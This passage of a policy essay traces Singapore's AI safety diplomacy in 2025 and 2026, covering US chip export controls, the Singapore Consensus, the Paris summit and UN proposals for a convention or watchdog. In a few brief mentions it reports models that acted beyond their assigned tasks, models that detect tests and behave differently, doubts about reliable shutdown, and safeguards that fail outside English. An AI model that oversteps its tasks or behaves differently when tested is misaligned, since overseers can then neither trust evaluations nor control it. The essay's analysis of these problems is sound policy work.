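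Singapore's membership of Pax Silica did not protect it from the rule, which put it in the same category as Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, all founding members of WAICO. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor, reports that the American commerce secretary put off adding Singapore several times before giving way to criticism. Much of that criticism concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping Chinese users get round the controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Singapore and the United States are both investigating it.

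Teo, who was on stage in San Francisco that day, said Singapore was asking American officials how the rule would work and how it could "facilitate trusted access" for legitimate businesses. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that she said Singapore will not tolerate companies that exploit their links with it to break foreign laws. Days earlier, her government had complained that American agencies gave it little help with its investigation. Asked about this, she declined to speculate on their reasons. In a separate answer, she said people should look at the whole relationship and "not just one part of it, at one point in time".

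The next day she met Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce. The two sides agreed to work out practical arrangements for continued access to advanced US chips, according to CNA's *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026). Tham's *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Wong then said Singapore could help the United States check how companies in Singapore use the chips.

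For Singapore, being a "trusted node" in practice means offering to help one power enforce controls aimed at the other, which is difficult to combine with being an impartial host. Teo can reasonably reply that she stated a general principle about foreign laws, and that a country that tolerates smuggling will soon have no chips. Officials in Beijing may still see the offer as taking sides.

The rule also limits how far companies can follow her advice to choose technology by value. A Singaporean company may decide that an American chip offers the best performance for the price and then fail to get a licence, so the chip's origin still matters. Teo had partly allowed for this in September 2025, when she said companies must consider whether geopolitics could make a technology "unreliable or unavailable".

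The exemption may matter more to the Exchange than the rule itself. American companies can keep bringing chips to Singapore if they report on them, but Chinese companies there get no such exemption. Teo said she was encouraged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still setting up activities in Singapore. Anthropic had opened an office and agreed in October to hold technical exchanges with Singapore's AI safety institutions. If Chinese companies move their AI work elsewhere, Singapore will find it harder to attract their engineers to a safety meeting.

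## How the meeting relates to the AI summits and the United Nations

Singapore also had reason to be tactful about the AI summits, because it wanted the governments that attend them to take the Exchange seriously. Teo described the meeting as an addition to existing work, while Tegmark called it a correction to the Paris summit two months earlier, which he thought had misled people about how much they agree on safety.

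### What happened in Paris

The AI Action Summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025. Attendees included President Emmanuel Macron of France, Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India, the Chinese vice-premier Zhang Guoqing and the American vice-president JD Vance, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. The summit ended with a declaration in favour of AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy", which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

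Davies reports that AI experts called the declaration "devoid of any meaning", and that the countries that refused to sign it cited its emptiness rather than opposition to AI safety. That explanation fits Britain better than the United States, because Britain complained that the text was vague about governance and national security, while Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry.

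Teo used the summit to present practical work on testing. One project with Japan tested whether the safeguards of large language models hold up in ten languages, including Malay, Farsi and Telugu. Developers train and test most safeguards in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. Teo said she was "most encouraged" by the international network of AI safety institutes, because its members were "taking joint action" as well as exchanging notes. GovInsider does not quote her on the declaration.

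### Teo's account and Tegmark's

In her April speech, Teo mentioned the Paris summit once, as the place where the International AI Safety Report was launched. She said the day's work would build on that report and on the first SCAI. The questions from that conference, she said, had since "informed global conversations", including those of a UN advisory body on AI. She did not mention the summit's declaration or the two governments that had refused to sign it.

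She came closer to criticism at a business conference that July. Teo (2025), in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI*, said the summits had begun at Bletchley Park as the AI Safety Summit, but that the French hosts in Paris had chosen to concentrate less on safety and "more on action". She then explained, without complaint, why Singapore also wants organisations of all kinds to adopt AI. The moderator had asked what Singapore did after Paris, so she could easily have presented the Exchange as an answer to the summit. She talked about Singapore's testing pilot instead and never mentioned the Exchange.

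Tegmark was much blunter, telling Davies that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that after Singapore he felt "much more optimistic about the next summit". He hoped that before meeting again in India, governments would start treating AI like biotechnology, where new drugs have to pass trials.

The researchers did agree on a good deal, as Tegmark said, but the quarrel in Paris was between governments, and researchers who agree on what to study cannot settle whether governments should regulate. Some of the governments' disagreement was real and has lasted. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" and repeated his view that AI safety warnings are a hoax, according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). Tegmark's hope for drug-style trials of AI had also not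 been met by July 2026, when the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said AI had reached children "without the rigorous safety testing required for toys or medicine", as GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* reports.

As host, Singapore's government had several reasons to prefer Teo's account. It had endorsed the Paris statement. Calling the Exchange a correction would have embarrassed France and raised the question of whether the United States and Britain had been wrong to refuse to endorse the statement. Staff from Britain's AI safety institute and from American companies could attend a meeting described as an addition to existing efforts without taking sides. Tegmark could speak more freely, since he speaks for himself and for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

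Teo's officials at IMDA presented the Consensus the same way. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, they wrote that it brings "operational clarity" to the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and promised to keep working through such bodies. Diplomacy may not be the only reason for this presentation. Teo's account of the document's origins is also accurate, since its drafters did start from the International AI Safety Report.

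### What a meeting of researchers can do

Political leaders are the main participants at a summit, and they usually produce a declaration. Each government has to accept the wording, so the text tends towards phrases that nobody could object to. The main participants at the Exchange were researchers, who produced one technical document that no government had to sign. They could therefore be specific, for example by recommending a particular kind of experiment, without needing approval from the American, British or Chinese governments.

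The drawback is that the Consensus commits nobody to anything, and no organisation checks whether anyone is doing the research. The Paris declaration was not binding either, but voters and other governments can hold a government to a statement it has signed, which they cannot do with a list of research topics written by individuals.

The Exchange also has a narrower membership than a summit, and a far narrower one than the UN. Teo acknowledged this indirectly at a UN panel in New Delhi in February 2026, when she said that the UN's "unique value lies in its legitimacy and inclusiveness". She also said that AI governance was becoming "increasingly fragmented", with many initiatives and institutions. Singapore arguably added to this fragmentation by holding its own meeting, but the Exchange did not give companies another set of rules to follow. A shared research agenda may even reduce fragmentation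 if it leads countries to adopt the same tests.

### The second Exchange and the Geneva dialogue

Teo did not at first use the Consensus to promote Singapore at the UN. In September 2025 the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states. In *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, Teo (2025) "warmly" welcomed the forum, praised its inclusion of people from outside government and called for "a robust, science-based approach to governance". Her list of Singaporean contributions included a new scheme to share the country's frameworks and digital tools with other governments, but not the Consensus, which was then four months old.

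In February 2026, at the UN panel in New Delhi, Teo called the first Exchange a "very momentous event" and invited her colleagues to a second one in May. She told another audience that day that the second Exchange would update the research priorities, and she expected systems made up of several AI agents to "come up quite prominently".

She explained her reasoning at a third event, a panel on international coordination. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), she compared AI policy to the rules on how far apart aircraft must stay when using a runway, which regulators set only after research, testing and simulation. Asked about priorities for the next 12 months, she named the update of the Consensus and better testing tools.

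The second Exchange took place on 18 and 19 May 2026. It lasted a day longer than the first and again had more than 100 participants. Teo opened it by saying she hoped the research projects would be "a tangible way to move us from dialogue to action". A year earlier, she had similarly told the first Exchange that it would "move from questions to action". The offers of research funding were new, but she described them too vaguely to show how much action had followed the first Exchange.

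Teo came closest to Tegmark's view of events in the same speech. She said they had met that morning and discussed how the work begun 12 months earlier had "unexpectedly" proved timely. She also said that momentum and interest had begun to shift, and that Singapore was well placed to help steer AI in a safer direction. This implies that momentum had been moving away from safety in 2025, though she still did not blame Paris.

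The 2026 Consensus, published in July, was meant to persuade governments and companies to invest more in safety research, so that it keeps pace with what AI can do. Bengio and colleagues kept the original three areas and added a fourth, societal resilience, which the first version had treated as part of control. It covers preparing institutions and infrastructure for AI failures and misuse. They added it because a year of growing incidents had convinced them that preventing harm would not be enough. For example, they reported that new AI models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. If attackers can find flaws that quickly, defenders need to be able to fix them just as fast.

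Teo also wanted the work to reach the UN. She said that the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a local research organisation, to connect the Exchange with the Global Dialogue. The Dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. GovInsider describes it as the first time all 193 member states had met on AI governance, whereas a small group of technologically advanced countries and companies had largely driven the Bletchley summit.

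In Geneva, Teo gave a short speech on the benefits of AI, two sentences of which were about the Exchange. Teo (2026), in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue*, told delegates that "so much is still unknown about AI risks" and that Singapore had "therefore" hosted the experts who wrote the Consensus. She was repeating the April 2025 argument that research is urgent because the science is young. The speech introduced the Consensus to far more governments than had been at the Exchange. It is much less clear that any of them used it. GovInsider's report from Geneva summarises the Consensus but mentions no decision there that drew on it.

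### The turn towards rules

Singapore's leaders began asking for more than research in the autumn of 2026. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI had said their models acted beyond their assigned tasks. In late September, Prime Minister Wong joined the leaders of 19 other countries and the European Commission in a declaration led by Finland and Norway. The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols and governments for common standards. According to AsiaOne, they also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI passes certain capability levels.

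Two days after Wong announced that he had joined, Tan Kiat How, Teo's deputy at the ministry, spoke at a forum in Singapore on China. He said countries could find common ground on evaluating AI and reporting incidents even if they regulate it differently (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

At the UN General Assembly on 26 September, the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, urged countries to consider every option, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", according to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). A framework convention, such as the UN's convention on climate change, is a treaty that sets out general principles and creates institutions but leaves most of the detailed obligations for later. Garekar's headline makes Balakrishnan's words sound firmer than they were.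 At the Asia Society in New York, he had asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?", according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026).

Balakrishnan also thought the world might need an institution to do for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. He said it was "too late to call for a halt" to AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. He called instead for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave.

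On 12 October, Wong called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements, according to *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (Zaidi, 2026). On 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway, he made a much smaller proposal, the pilot for sharing incident reports. He argued that most of what is known about the safety of the leading models comes from their developers, while the businesses and governments that use them also see failures. Taking part would be voluntary, and small groups of interested countries could start without waiting for the rest.

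EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) notes that the hosts promised further talks among experts but gave no timetable and did not say that they had accepted the pilot. Wong also wanted countries to build on existing efforts. In February, the OECD's secretary-general had told the New Delhi panel about one, an emerging common framework for incident reporting that might grow into an international response centre.

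### Whether research was enough

Wong's pilot can be read as continuing the research agenda. Bengio and colleagues list shared incident reporting among the priorities that matter in every policy area they discuss. They also warn that laboratory tests are a poor guide to how AI systems behave in the real world. Reports of actual failures would help researchers find where the tests go wrong, so the pilot would provide evidence as well as oversight.

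A convention or a watchdog would also depend on the research. Balakrishnan wanted testing before deployment, but some recent models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A treaty that required developers to pass unreliable tests would risk the "false promise" that Teo had warned about in New Delhi. Balakrishnan also told the Asia Society that anyone who claims "absolute control of the kill switch is fooling you", and the Consensus lists reliable shutdown among the problems for scientists to work on.

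But the autumn proposals were also an admission that research alone had not been enough, since a research agenda cannot make a company report its failures. Bengio and colleagues had made much the same point in July. Singapore's leaders reached a similar conclusion after a summer of incidents and industry warnings, so the Consensus may have had little to do with the change.

There is no sign that either Balakrishnan or Wong credited the Consensus. Garekar's report of the UN speech does not mention it, nor do AsiaOne's and EconoTimes' reports of Wong's pilot. This is only weak evidence, because news reports leave out much of what a speaker says. Yet Balakrishnan told the General Assembly how Singapore was contributing to current efforts, and the example Garekar gives is the declaration led by Finland and Norway.

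Governments would also have to sign a convention, a difficulty the Exchange had avoided. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, had refused to sign even the non-binding text in Paris. Wong's pilot is more like the Exchange, since a few willing countries could begin without American consent. But it would be less useful without American participation, because the companies that know most about the failures of the leading models are American.
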